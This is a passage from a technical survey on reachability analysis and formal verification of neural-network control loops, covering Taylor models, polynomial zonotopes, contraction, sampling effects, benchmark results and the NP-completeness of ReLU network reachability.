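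Symbolic remainders, which POLAR adapts from methods for differential equations, address a related loss between the layers of the network. Instead of computing a new interval after every matrix multiplication, POLAR stores the original interval and the product of the matrices applied to it since. Suppose two successive layers both apply the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a pair of errors of up to ±0.1. Computing an interval after each layer gives ±0.2 and then ±0.4. The product of the two matrices doubles each error, so the symbolic version gives ±0.2. It avoids wrapping because it uses |A²|, which can be much smaller than |A|².

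Symbolic remainders do not recover the relation between a neuron's approximation error and the state, because that error is represented as an interval from the start. Terms above the degree limit are also moved into the remainder. Once the remainder is much larger than the polynomial's range, a Taylor model is little better than an interval.

### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA, a general toolbox for reachability analysis, also offers polynomial zonotopes, another way to represent curved sets. Each generator of an ordinary zonotope is multiplied by its own independent factor, but a polynomial zonotope also allows generators to be multiplied by products and powers of shared factors. For example, the points (α, α²), with α between −1 and 1, form exactly the parabola that no convex set could follow in Eijgenraam's example.

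To analyse one control step, the tool expresses the state and the network's output in the same factors. If x = α and u = −0.5α, their sum is exactly 0.5α. Within the network, the tool replaces each activation with a low-degree polynomial, applies it to the neuron's input and covers the error with a new generator that has its own independent factor. These extra generators form an ordinary zonotope, rather than the box used in a basic Taylor model, so linear maps do not wrap the accumulated errors.

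The drawback is that the list of terms grows rapidly. Squaring an expression with 20 terms can produce 210 terms, and a network repeats this in each layer. The tool must therefore merge small terms into independent generators, and each merge discards the relation between those terms and the initial state. As in POLAR, each neuron's approximation error is not linked to the state that caused it.

### Linear network bounds inside the plant's model

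A compromise that needs less computation keeps the Taylor model for the plant and uses CROWN for the network. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that Taylor models passed through a network are often too loose when the polynomials are linear and too computationally demanding when they have a higher degree. CROWN takes the later layers into account, so its linear bounds are often much tighter for moderate extra computation.

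CROWN's upper and lower bounds normally have different slopes, but a linear Taylor model has one slope and an interval, so the 2026 method makes CROWN use the same slope for both bounds. If the network's output lies between Kx + b₁ and Kx + b₂, it equals Kx plus a number between b₁ and b₂, which is a linear Taylor model. CROWN also requires a box as its input set, so the method rewrites the network to take the variables of the state's Taylor model as inputs, which range over a box. The result then goes into the plant's differential equation. CROWN-Reach likewise combines linear network bounds with Taylor models for the plant.

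This keeps the linear part of the controller's response, which in the toy example is the whole response. The interval has to cover any curvature, even where a polynomial of degree 2 would have captured it. Using the same slope for both bounds can also reduce accuracy, since the best upper and lower lines are rarely parallel.

For plants in discrete time, a tool can apply linear bound propagation to the whole loop. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used descendant of CROWN, treats f(x, π(x)) as a single chain of operations, with the plant's formulas as further layers. The tool combines the direct effect of x and its effect through the controller into one coefficient before it computes any range. For linear plants, Everett and colleagues had already substituted the network's linear bounds into the update rule, and Jafarpour and colleagues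 note that their interaction-based method reduces to the same calculation when the enclosure is a box. The tutorial's basic procedure outputs a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. It keeps the relation between state and control within a step, but the next step starts from a box, with no record of which earlier state led to which point in it.

### How quickly the network's error can take over

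A worked example in Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, shows that a tool can keep the main relation and still lose precision within a few steps. The plant has two state variables, with x₁′ = x₂ − x₁³ and x₂′ = u, and both start between 0.7 and 0.9. The authors analysed it with POLAR and recorded the remainders of the Taylor models for the network and for the plant's motion:

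| Control step | Network remainder | Dynamics remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Third | ±0.98 | ±0.17 |
| Fourth | ±4.47 | ±0.46 |

In one step the network's remainder grew by a factor of 4.6 and that of the dynamics by 2.7. Tian and colleagues conclude that the network causes most of the overestimation. The table partly supports this, since the network's remainder grew faster and an error of ±4.47 in u directly affects how fast x₂ can change. But the first column is in units of control input and the second in units of state, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Each error also contributes to the other in later steps, and the table covers only one example with one tool.

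Their remedy is to change the controller so that bounding it separately from the plant loses no relation between the state and the control input. Before training, they insert an abstraction layer between the input and the first hidden layer. It divides the range of each state variable into equal intervals, which cuts the state space into small boxes, or cells. The layer passes on only the limits of the cell that contains the current state, so the network must return the same control input for every state in that cell. The layer's parameters stay fixed during training, and standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can train the rest of the network.

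To verify the loop, the tool BBReach finds the cells that the current enclosure overlaps and runs the network once for each. It then computes the plant's motion from each cell under that constant input and combines the results. Within a cell, u does not depend on x, so bounding the two separately loses nothing. The tool needs no approximation of the network, so the network's size and activation functions do not affect the soundness of the result.

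In the one-variable example, let the cells be 0.1 wide and let the controller apply −0.5 times the midpoint of the cell. For states between 0.9 and 1, the input is −0.475, so the next state lies between 0.425 and 0.525. Covering the range from −1 to 1 takes twenty runs of the controller, which together bound the next state within [−0.525, 0.525], close to the [−0.5, 0.5] of the original loop.

Tian and colleagues report that controllers trained this way earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks, and that BBReach was tighter and faster than the tools they compared it with. However, the method cannot verify a controller already trained without the abstraction layer. The control input also jumps at the border between cells. Smaller cells make the jumps smaller but multiply the number of runs. An enclosure that spans 20 cells in every direction contains 400 cells in two dimensions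 and 64 million in six. BBReach limits the number of sets it carries forward by merging neighbouring ones, which can add unreachable states. It must still enclose the plant's nonlinear motion, so the error in the dynamics remains.

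## How much of the growth belongs to the system rather than to the method?

In the examples so far, the enclosure grew although the true set shrank or kept its size. Other loops drive neighbouring states apart, and a sound enclosure has to grow with them. An engineer whose proof fails at step 31 needs to know which kind of growth caused the failure, because a better tool can remove only the growth that the method adds. If the states themselves are spreading, the proof needs a smaller initial set or a different controller.

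### A loop that no method can follow for long

The doubling map is a standard example of chaos. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.6 goes to 0.2. Each step doubles the distance between two nearby states. Suppose a sensor locates the initial state within an interval 10⁻⁶ wide. After k steps the exact set of possible states has width 2ᵏ × 10⁻⁶, which passes 1 at the twentieth step. From then on the state could be anywhere in the unit interval, so every sound enclosure must contain the whole interval. A sensor a thousand times more accurate would postpone this by only ten steps.

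The true set stops growing once it fills the interval from 0 to 1. The state stays in that interval forever, so chaos rules out long-range predictions of where the state is, but not every safety guarantee. A computed enclosure can keep growing beyond the interval unless the tool can prove a bound.

### Three measures of true spreading

Let F be the closed-loop update. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all pairs of states. After k steps, the true set is therefore at most Lᵏ times its initial width. However, L depends only on the pairs of states that F spreads apart the most, so the true set may shrink even if L is well above 1.

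*Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (Spandl, 2010) analyses such a case, the logistic map x⁺ = r·x(1 − x). With r = 2.5, its Lipschitz constant on the unit interval is 2.5, but every state strictly between 0 and 1 converges to 0.6, where the slope is only −0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent (dependency loss), so it maps the limits l and u to 2.5·l(1 − u) and 2.5·u(1 − l), which are exactly 2.5 times as far apart. An interval 10⁻⁶ wide around 0.6 grows to 0.93 in 15 steps, while the true set shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The enclosure of this stable system therefore grows faster than an interval under the doubling map, which only doubles in width at each step.

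For plants in continuous time, the matrix measure gives a similar bound. For a matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h, as h falls to 0.

Over a short time h, the system x′ = Ax multiplies the state by about I + hA, so the matrix measure of A is the fastest rate at which the distance between two states can start to grow. Unlike a norm, it can be negative. It is also called the logarithmic norm, and *Contraction analysis of switched systems* (2011) credits Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii with introducing it independently in the late 1950s. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the measure is the largest row total, where the total for row i is a_ii plus the absolute values of the row's other entries.

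For a nonlinear loop, A is the matrix of partial derivatives at the current state. If its measure never exceeds some number m, the distance between two trajectories after time t is at most e^(mt) times the initial distance. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) calls the loop contracting when m is negative, and calls |m| its contraction rate. Jafarpour and colleagues compared three ways of bounding the control input on a linear plant whose closed-loop matrix has rows (−2, 1) and (−2, −5). The measure of this matrix is the larger of −1 and −3, so the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

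Trajectories can converge even when the measure is positive, because the measure depends on the coordinates. In continuous time, the matrix for the earlier loop with a position and a velocity has rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1.5). All its trajectories converge, but its measure is 1 in the original coordinates and about −0.09 in suitably tilted ones. The value of 1 is the rate at which a square, upright box around the states starts to grow, and here that growth comes from wrapping.

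The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average exponential rate at which nearby states separate or converge along an actual trajectory. With one state variable, it is the long-run average of ln|F′(x)| over the states visited. With several variables, the largest exponent belongs to the direction that stretches fastest. A very small set of width w becomes roughly e^(λk)·w wide after k steps, for as long as it stays small. The exponent is ln 2, about 0.69, for the doubling map and about −0.69 for the logistic map with r = 2.5. The Lipschitz constant and the contraction rate give upper bounds on growth, whereas a positive Lyapunov exponent shows that growth occurs.

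Spandl proved that, for smooth maps of an interval with positive λ, any algorithm that follows a trajectory to a fixed relative accuracy loses at least λ/ln 2 binary digits of precision per step. His own algorithm loses no more than this under mild conditions, so the system accounts for all of the loss in this case.

### Why the enclosure of a stable loop can suddenly explode

The recursion below is an illustration with invented numbers:

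w⁺ = a·w + c·w².

Here w is the width of the enclosure and w⁺ its width one step later. The factor a is the true contraction of small sets, and c·w² is the approximation error that the tool adds. The error is quadratic because the gap between a smooth curve and its straight-line approximation grows with the square of the width.

The width stays constant at w = (1 − a)/c. Below this threshold the contraction outweighs the error and the enclosure shrinks to a point. Above it the error wins. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.5 the threshold is 0.4, and two initial sets on either side of it develop as follows:

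| Step | Enclosure from 0.38 | Enclosure from 0.42 | True width from 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.045 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 1.08 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 87 | 0.005 |

Near the threshold the two effects almost cancel, so both enclosures change little for several steps. Once the width is well above 0.4, the squared term dominates and each step enlarges the enclosure by a larger factor than the one before. By step 10 the enclosure has grown by only a third, so an engineer who stopped there might expect similar growth over the next ten steps.

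Disturbances lower the threshold. If each step also adds 0.015, the true width settles at 0.075. The enclosure settles at 0.1 if it starts below 0.3 and grows without bound if it starts above. If each step adds more than 0.02, the enclosure has no stable width and grows without bound even from a single point, although the true width would still settle near 0.1.

The logistic map is a real example. Spandl replaces the naive calculation with the mean value form, which maps the interval's midpoint exactly and multiplies its half-width e by the map's steepest slope inside the interval. Around the fixed point 0.6, this gives e⁺ = 0.5e + 5e². The enclosure now shrinks, as it should, if the initial half-width is below 0.1. But if the initial interval extends beyond 0.5 and 0.7, the enclosure grows, even though the states in that interval still converge to 0.6.

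Two assumptions behind the recursion often fail for neural loops. The first is that the error grows with the square of the width. When a ReLU's kink lies inside the range, the error is instead proportional to the width, which effectively raises a. The enclosure for the earlier loop with two cancelling ReLU terms grew by a factor of 1.025 at every width, so it had no threshold. In such cases, a smaller set helps only if it does not contain the kink. The second assumption is that the tool is exact for very small sets. Wrapping and dependency loss can push a above 1 however small the set is, and the enclosure then grows from every starting width.

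Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, proved a bound of this kind for a box-based method. They assumed for simplicity that the network acts continuously. Without disturbances, the distance from a true trajectory to the limits of the box is at most

e^(mt)·d + ℓ·ε·(e^(mt) − 1)/m,

where d is the initial distance, ε the largest error in the network's bounds, and ℓ a limit on how strongly the control input affects the plant. If m is negative, the first term dies out and the second never exceeds ℓ·ε/|m|. But both m and ε are worst cases over the whole region that the enclosures cover, so a wider enclosure can increase both of them.

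In this formula, m is the rate for the enlarged system that computes the box's upper and lower limits, so it includes some of the method's own looseness. Harapanahalli and colleagues also give a simple estimate of m, which is the rate of the plant alone plus ℓ times the Lipschitz constant of the network bounds. For the linear plant above, that is −1 + 1 × 6 = 5. Over one time unit, the estimate allows errors to grow 148-fold, although the true distances shrink to 37% or less. The estimate counts the controller's whole response as growth, even where it pulls states together, so a large estimated rate is weak evidence that the system itself is unstable.

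### Measuring the gap

The usual check is to simulate many trajectories and compare their spread with the enclosure. The smallest box around the sampled states at step k cannot be larger than the smallest box around the true set. If the samples span 0.9 and the enclosure spans 1.0, a better method could narrow the enclosure by 10% at most. If the samples span only 0.1, most of the enclosure's width probably comes from the method. Everett's comparison on the double integrator used this principle, and Harapanahalli and colleagues plotted 200 trajectories over their enclosures for the double integrator and for a vehicle with four state variables.

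The gap between the computed enclosure and the sampled states overstates the method's share of the growth when the samples miss extreme states, as they easily do in high dimensions. For example, the average of 12 independent state variables, each between −1 and 1, also ranges from −1 to 1, but 200 random samples typically reach only about ±0.45. Even if the enclosure were exact, the comparison would attribute more than half its width to the method. Simulating from all 4,096 corners of the initial box solves this for a linear loop, but in a nonlinear loop the trajectory that reaches the extreme state may start inside the box.

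In chaotic loops, rounding errors grow as fast as any other difference between states. A simulation of the doubling map in double precision loses one of its 53 binary digits at each step and ends at exactly zero. Simulated states from a long chaotic run may therefore lie outside the reachable set.

An inner approximation, a set that provably contains only reachable states, avoids these problems. The true reachable set must be at least that large. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021), which builds on work by Goubault and Putot, uses such sets to judge the quality of an enclosure. If the inner approximation contains an unsafe state, the system is unsafe, and no tighter enclosure can prove it safe.

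Comparing two sound enclosures of the same set can also show that one is loose. For the vehicle, one setting of the method gave a final box with a volume of 1.988, and a setting that took more computation gave 0.787. The tightest box around the true set fits inside the smaller box, so the method added at least 60% of the first volume. The comparison does not show how much of the remaining 0.787 comes from the system.

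Simulated sensitivities give an estimate of the true spread with less computation. A sensitivity matrix lists how much each final state variable changes per unit change in each initial one, and the estimate is the matrix's norm multiplied by the radius of the initial set. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) explains that this estimate is a valid bound for linear systems, but for nonlinear systems it omits an error that grows with the square of the radius.

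### When part of the loop is learned

A system that steers by camera has no formula for the image each state produces. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained a network to generate the image from the state and verified the loop with that network in place of the camera. They tested this on a simulated car's braking system and three standard control tasks.

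Geng and colleagues distinguish two reasons for an inconclusive result. A "mixed" cell of initial states contains some that satisfy the specification and some that violate it, so no enclosure can settle the whole cell. In a "loose" cell, the states either all satisfy the specification or all violate it, but the enclosure is too wide to show which. To tell the two apart, the procedure simulates trajectories and fits a statistical model to how far each one stays from violating the specification. The model can misclassify a cell, but this affects only how the tool splits it, and the final verdict still comes from a sound enclosure.

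They found that the image part of the loop caused most of the remaining looseness in the bounds. Earlier image generators took a random input, and the verifier had to cover its full range at every step. The new generator narrowed the bounds on the safety margin by a factor of 1.9 to 69 compared with one of these. The extra width came from the camera model, since the plant and the controller were unchanged. The guarantee applies to the loop with generated images, and it carries over to the real camera only as far as those images match the camera's.

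### What a contracting controller changes

Training for high reward does not guarantee that a loop contracts. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimated Lyapunov exponents for controllers trained with three standard algorithms on seven simulated tasks. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced negative exponents on the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the walking and running tasks, which have 18 state variables, all three algorithms produced positive exponents. In one walking task, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different behaviour after about 50 steps.

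In the chaotic loops, the Lyapunov exponents summed to a negative number. A small set of states therefore loses volume while stretching in at least one direction, and it must also fold because the trajectories stay in a bounded region. Long, thin, folded sets are especially hard to enclose tightly in a box, so the system's own spreading can also make the method's bounds looser.

Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to the training of the third algorithm, Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment. The penalty grows when repeated predictions from the same state disagree. On a task where a simulated walker must stand, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while the reward fell only from 973 to 962. If the exponents are read as rates per step, a difference of 10⁻⁴ takes about 141 steps to reach size 1 with the penalty and 55 without it. The results on other tasks were more modest.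 The exponent stayed positive in six of the seven and rose slightly in one. The exponents are averages over sampled trajectories, so even a negative one would not prove that every pair of trajectories converges.

If a controller makes the loop contract, the effects of earlier differences and disturbances fade, and the true reachable set no longer limits how many steps can be verified. In the recursion above, a smaller a also raises the threshold: with c = 0.5, lowering a from 0.8 to 0.6 doubles it to 0.8. A box-based tool benefits most if the loop contracts when distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference, because axis-aligned boxes then shrink too, provided that the tool bounds the controller and the plant jointly and the network error is small. However, some tasks conflict with contraction. If a vehicle may pass an obstacle on either side, its controller has to send some neighbouring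 states in different directions, and a sound enclosure must cover both routes.

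## What happens between the controller's samples?

A physical plant moves continuously, but a digital controller reads its state only at fixed instants. The network computes an input from each reading, and the actuators keep that input constant until the next one. This is sample-and-hold control, and the constant input is also known as a zero-order hold. With samples at times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, Harapanahalli and colleagues write the loop, disturbances aside, as

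x′(t) = f(x(t), π(x(t_j))) for t between t_j and t_(j+1).

The plant responds to its current state, while the network's output depends on the state at the last sample.

A proof that covers only the sampling instants can miss a collision between them, even if it uses the exact position at each sample. Suppose a vehicle starts at position 0 with speed 1 at t = 0, and the controller holds an acceleration of −2 until the next sample at t = 1. The position at time t is t − t², which is 0 at both samples but 0.25 at t = 0.5. If the unsafe region begins at 0.2, the vehicle is inside it from about t = 0.28 to t = 0.72.

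If the sampling period is T and the acceleration never exceeds a in magnitude, the position strays by at most aT²/8 from the straight line between two consecutive sampled positions. In the example, this bound is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, and the vehicle reaches it exactly. Halving the sampling period divides the bound by four.

### Enclosing the whole interval

Tools for continuous plants use a validated integrator, a solver for differential equations that returns guaranteed bounds instead of estimates. CROWN-Reach relies on one called Flow*, and JuliaReach, another reachability tool, has its own, TMJets. The details differ, but a typical control step runs as follows:

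1. The tool bounds the network's output over the enclosure at the sampling instant. Each trajectory keeps its own input until the next sample.
2. It chooses a short substep of length h and guesses a box B around the current set. If the current set, moved for any time up to h at any velocity that occurs in B, stays inside B, then no trajectory leaves B during the substep.
3. It expands the solution in powers of time and uses B to bound the terms it leaves out. The result is an enclosure for every moment of the substep.
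4. It compares this enclosure with the unsafe set, but passes only the set at the end of the substep to the next one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the next sample.

For the vehicle, a single substep of length 1 gives a very rough box, which allows any position from −1 to 1 because the speed stays between −1 and 1. With four substeps, each starting from the exact position and speed, the highest position in any box is 0.3125, and with ten it is 0.26. If the unsafe region began at 0.3 instead of 0.2, four substeps would be too few to prove the vehicle safe, but ten would be enough.

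Because the acceleration is constant here, the expansion in the third step gives exactly t − t². The tool still has to bound that formula over the substep. Plain interval arithmetic over the whole period again gives −1 to 1, because it treats the two occurrences of t as independent (dependency loss).

Fast plants need short substeps even if the controller samples slowly. For x′ = ax, a box from −r to r passes the check in the second step only if it contains the current set plus a movement of h|a|r, so h|a| must be below 1. A plant with a = −20 therefore needs substeps shorter than 0.05.

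Each control step requires one analysis of the network plus the computation for all the substeps. In the vehicle experiment by Harapanahalli and colleagues, the controller acts every 0.25 seconds and the integration step is 0.01 seconds, so each network analysis serves 25 integration steps. They report that the network analysis is usually the larger part of the computation. Their theorem concerns exact solutions of the equations for the box's limits, but they integrate with a plain Euler scheme, so a strict proof would also have to account for the Euler error.

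A validated integrator does more work per substep, and the accuracy it needs depends on the plant. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the settings that four tools used in a yearly friendly competition. For a pendulum, JuliaReach expanded the solution to order 5 in time with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, but kept only linear terms in the initial state and split the initial set into 12 boxes to compensate.

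For a reach specification, checking a single instant can work better than covering the whole interval. JuliaReach verified a small car that has to reach a box around the origin within 10 time units. In simulations, the car arrived only at the last moment, so the tool checked the goal at exactly t = 10 rather than over the last substep, which gave a tighter reachable set.

### Replacing the plant with Euler steps

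Many tools avoid differential equations altogether and analyse a discrete-time version of the plant. The simplest way to obtain one is the forward Euler rule,

x(k+1) = x(k) + δ·f(x(k), π(x(k))),

which assumes that every state variable keeps its initial rate of change for the whole step δ. For the vehicle with speed 1 and acceleration −2, one Euler step of length 1 gives a final position of 1 instead of 0. With n equal substeps the error is 1/n, so even 100 of them leave the position wrong by 0.01.

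This is a different problem from the missing interval, because the Euler model is wrong at the sampling instants. Its error can also make an unsafe system look safe. A vehicle that starts at rest from position 0 with an acceleration of 2 reaches position 1 after one time unit, but a single Euler step leaves it at 0. If there is a wall at 0.5, a tool could correctly prove that the Euler model stays short of it over that step, even though the real vehicle would hit it.

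A linear plant has an exact update rule when its input is held constant between samples. Harapanahalli and colleagues use one for the double integrator with a period of 1. The new position is the old position plus the speed plus half the acceleration. For the vehicle, this rule gives the correct final position of 0 but still misses the peak of 0.25.

A nonlinear plant rarely has such a formula, but the tool can bound the Euler error and add it to the enclosure. The error of one step is at most δ²/2 times the largest second derivative of the state during the step. That maximum depends on which states the plant can pass through, so the tool needs the same kind of rough box as a validated integrator. Without the error term, the proof holds only for the Euler system.

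To compare CROWN-Reach with CLIPPER, which works in discrete time, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace the integration in Flow* with the Euler rule and drop both the rough box and the remainder for the motion during a step. They warn that performance in continuous time does not automatically carry over to discrete time, because the closed loop behaves differently.

### One pendulum, three verdicts

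The competition provides an unplanned experiment on how much behaviour between samples matters, because different tools run its benchmarks with different treatments of time. The standard version of the benchmarks has a continuous plant and a sampled controller. For tools that need discrete time, the organisers prescribe forward Euler. The interval tool immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the network updates its output at every moment. The 2026 edition reused the 12 benchmarks of 2025, and Akinwande and colleagues evaluated CLIPPER on nine of them.

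One benchmark is a pendulum that a motor should bring towards the upright position. It starts at an angle of 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular velocity of 0 to 0.2, and the controller samples every 0.05 seconds. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 throughout the interval from 0.5 to 1 second. In another benchmark, TORA, a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. Two of its controllers, one with a sigmoid network and one with a tanh network, must bring the cart to a goal within 5 seconds.

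| Version of the loop | Evidence | Pendulum | TORA, both reach controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous plant, sampled controller | Proofs by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach | Holds | Holds |
| Continuous plant, continuous feedback | Simulation (pendulum) and proofs (TORA) by immrax | Fails | Holds |
| Euler steps | Sampled trajectories by Akinwande and colleagues | Fails | Fails |

The two papers use the same physical constants, initial set, period and permitted angles for the pendulum. The Euler version is easier in one respect, because it checks the angle at only 11 instants instead of throughout half a second. Its failure must therefore come from the changed dynamics.

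A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the pendulum starts at an angle of 1.175 with an angular velocity of 0.2 and undergoes a constant angular acceleration of −2.2. After half a second its angle is 1. Ten Euler steps over the same interval give 1.0275, because each step updates the angle using the velocity at the start of the step and ignores the acceleration during it. In the benchmark the acceleration varies, but an error of this size is enough to reverse a verdict with so little margin.

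The failure under continuous feedback is more surprising, since faster feedback normally helps. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set in which the pendulum is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds. One possible reason is that a sampled controller briefly keeps pushing as if the pendulum were still further away, which brings it in slightly faster. The controller meets this specification only with the hold, so a proof that assumes continuous feedback would not describe the sampled system.

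TORA needs more care. The two papers scale the sigmoid controller's output differently, and the discrete version checks the goal only every 0.5 seconds. But neither difference can explain the failure, because with the Euler rule and the stated step no controller could succeed. The cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ obey

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃,

where x₃ is the angle of the weight. Apart from the small last term, this is Moore's frictionless oscillator, whose state circles the origin at a constant distance. An Euler step of 0.5 multiplies that distance by √1.25, or about 1.12, so it triples in ten steps.

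The cart starts near (−0.76, −0.44). The goal extends from −0.1 to 0.2 in position and from −0.9 to −0.6 in velocity. Without the last term, the true state after 5 seconds would be about (0.21, −0.85), right beside the goal, while the tenth Euler state would be about (1.51, −2.21), which is 1.85 from the goal. Since sin x₃ never exceeds 1, the weight can shift that Euler state by at most 0.87, however the motor turns it, so it cannot move the state into the goal. It cannot move the earlier Euler states there either.

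However, the stated definitions do not fit all of the published results. A third TORA controller must keep x₁ between −2 and 2 for 20 steps of length 1, and Akinwande and colleagues list five tools as having certified this instance. Under the Euler rule with that step, x₁ is at most −2.1 after three steps from every initial state, again whatever the controller does. The experiments may have used a different step from the stated one. If the same is true of the two reach instances, they may have failed for another reason, such as too short a total time, so the pendulum is clearer evidence.

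### How often should the controller sample?

Control engineers usually prefer a high sampling frequency because the controller can react sooner to changes and the plant moves unobserved for less time between samples. But ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that a higher frequency means more steps over the same period. Each step adds approximation error, and earlier studies found that the region they could prove safe shrank as the frequency rose.

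Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, measured this trade-off for a car that brakes for an obstacle it sees through a camera. They divided the states into cells and looked for cells that simulation had not shown to be unsafe but that their method could not prove safe either. The figures are for their most precise setting, which analyses three control steps at a time:

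| Control frequency | Inconclusive cells | Increase in unsafe cells found by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 38.7% | – |
| 10 Hz | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| 5 Hz | 3.5% | 4.4% |

Running the controller at a lower frequency made the car slightly less safe but much easier to verify. An engineer who chose the frequency with the largest region proven safe would therefore pick the slower, less safe controller.

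The size of the effect depends on how the method loses precision. Errors in the bounds on the control input need not accumulate faster at a higher frequency, because each input acts for a shorter time. Rounding a set outwards to whole cells is different because it happens once per analysis, however little the plant has moved. Akinwande and colleagues describe the braking system as having speeds from 0 to 30 divided into 100 cells, each 0.3 wide. Three steps at 20 Hz last 0.15 seconds, so if the car decelerates at less than 2, it loses less than 0.3 of speed and part of the set stays in its original speed cell. After rounding, the set includes the possibility that the car never slows down. At 5 Hz, three steps last 0.6 seconds, so this happens only for decelerations below 0.5.

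Wrapping also occurs once per step, but its total effect can level off as the steps get shorter, as it did for Moore's rotating square. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps are also why most tools fail on the CartPole benchmark, which has 500 control steps.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues treat the controller as continuous, which removes the sampling steps. Their test case is an aircraft that uses camera images to steer along a taxiway at 5 metres per second. Earlier work had analysed it at one sample per second, so the aircraft moved 5 metres between readings. The new method divides the states into cells. For each cell, it fits a linear function to the network's output and adds an interval to cover the difference between the two. CORA can then analyse the plant and this simpler controller together as one differential equation.

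The linear function must remain valid wherever the aircraft goes during the analysis step, which is not known in advance. The method therefore simulates trajectories from the cell, draws a region around them and enlarges it by a safety margin. After computing the reachable set, it checks that every intermediate set stays inside the region. If one does not, it enlarges the region, fits the function again and repeats the analysis. The guarantee also requires a proof that the interval covers the network's true output throughout the region, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found difficult to obtain with existing network verifiers.

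The resulting proof applies to a controller that reacts instantly. A digital controller on a real aircraft would still sample at intervals, so the proof applies to it only if the analysis also bounds the difference between the held input and the continuous one.

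## Can the reachable set be computed exactly?

The methods described so far enclose the true reachable set, and the extra states in each enclosure loosen the next one. An exact computation would avoid this, and it is possible in principle for one common class of loops, in which a ReLU network controls a linear plant whose input stays constant between samples. The plant has an exact linear update rule, and the network is affine on any region where none of its units switches on or off. Together they form a piecewise-affine map, which divides the state space into finitely many polytopes and applies a formula of the form Ax + b on each. Such a formula maps polytopes to polytopes, so if the initial set is a polytope, every R(k) is a finite union of polytopes.

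For example, the plant x⁺ = 2x + u can have a controller with a single hidden neuron, u = 1 − 4·ReLU(x). The next state is then 1 + 2x for negative x and 1 − 2x for positive x. If the initial set is [−1, 1], each half of it maps onto all of [−1, 1] in one step, so the exact reachable set is [−1, 1] at every step.

### A fixed horizon: decidable but NP-complete

A tool can check whether such a loop can be in an unsafe polytope at step k by joining k copies of the controller and plant into one long network. The plant's linear rule merges into the weights, and the state can pass through a ReLU layer unchanged because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). The tool must then decide whether a single ReLU network can produce an output in one polytope from an input in another, which is an NP-complete problem. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that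 none exists.

Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the solver Reluplex, published a proof in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a suitable input and ran the network on it, but they did not show that if a suitable input exists, there is one with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active. This makes all the conditions linear, so a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a matching input exists. The same argument supplies the missing limit on the number of digits.

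The other half of the proof encodes 3SAT as a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Network inputs are real numbers, so the network needs a test that accepts only 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), which was meant to give a value between 0 and ε only if x lies within ε of 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0 at x = 0.2, so it wrongly accepts 0.2. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The clause above becomes ReLU(C − A − B), which is 1 if the chosen values violate the clause and 0 if they satisfy it.

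Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains NP-hard even for two simple kinds of network: those with one hidden layer and one output, and those whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units does not exceed a fixed constant.

In a closed loop, repetition itself adds difficulty. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) proved in *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* that, for continuous piecewise-affine maps, reachability within a given number of steps is NP-complete even with two state variables. A ReLU network can compute any such map exactly, and in two dimensions the number of neurons it needs is polynomial in the number of pieces, so the same problem is NP-hard for ReLU loops.

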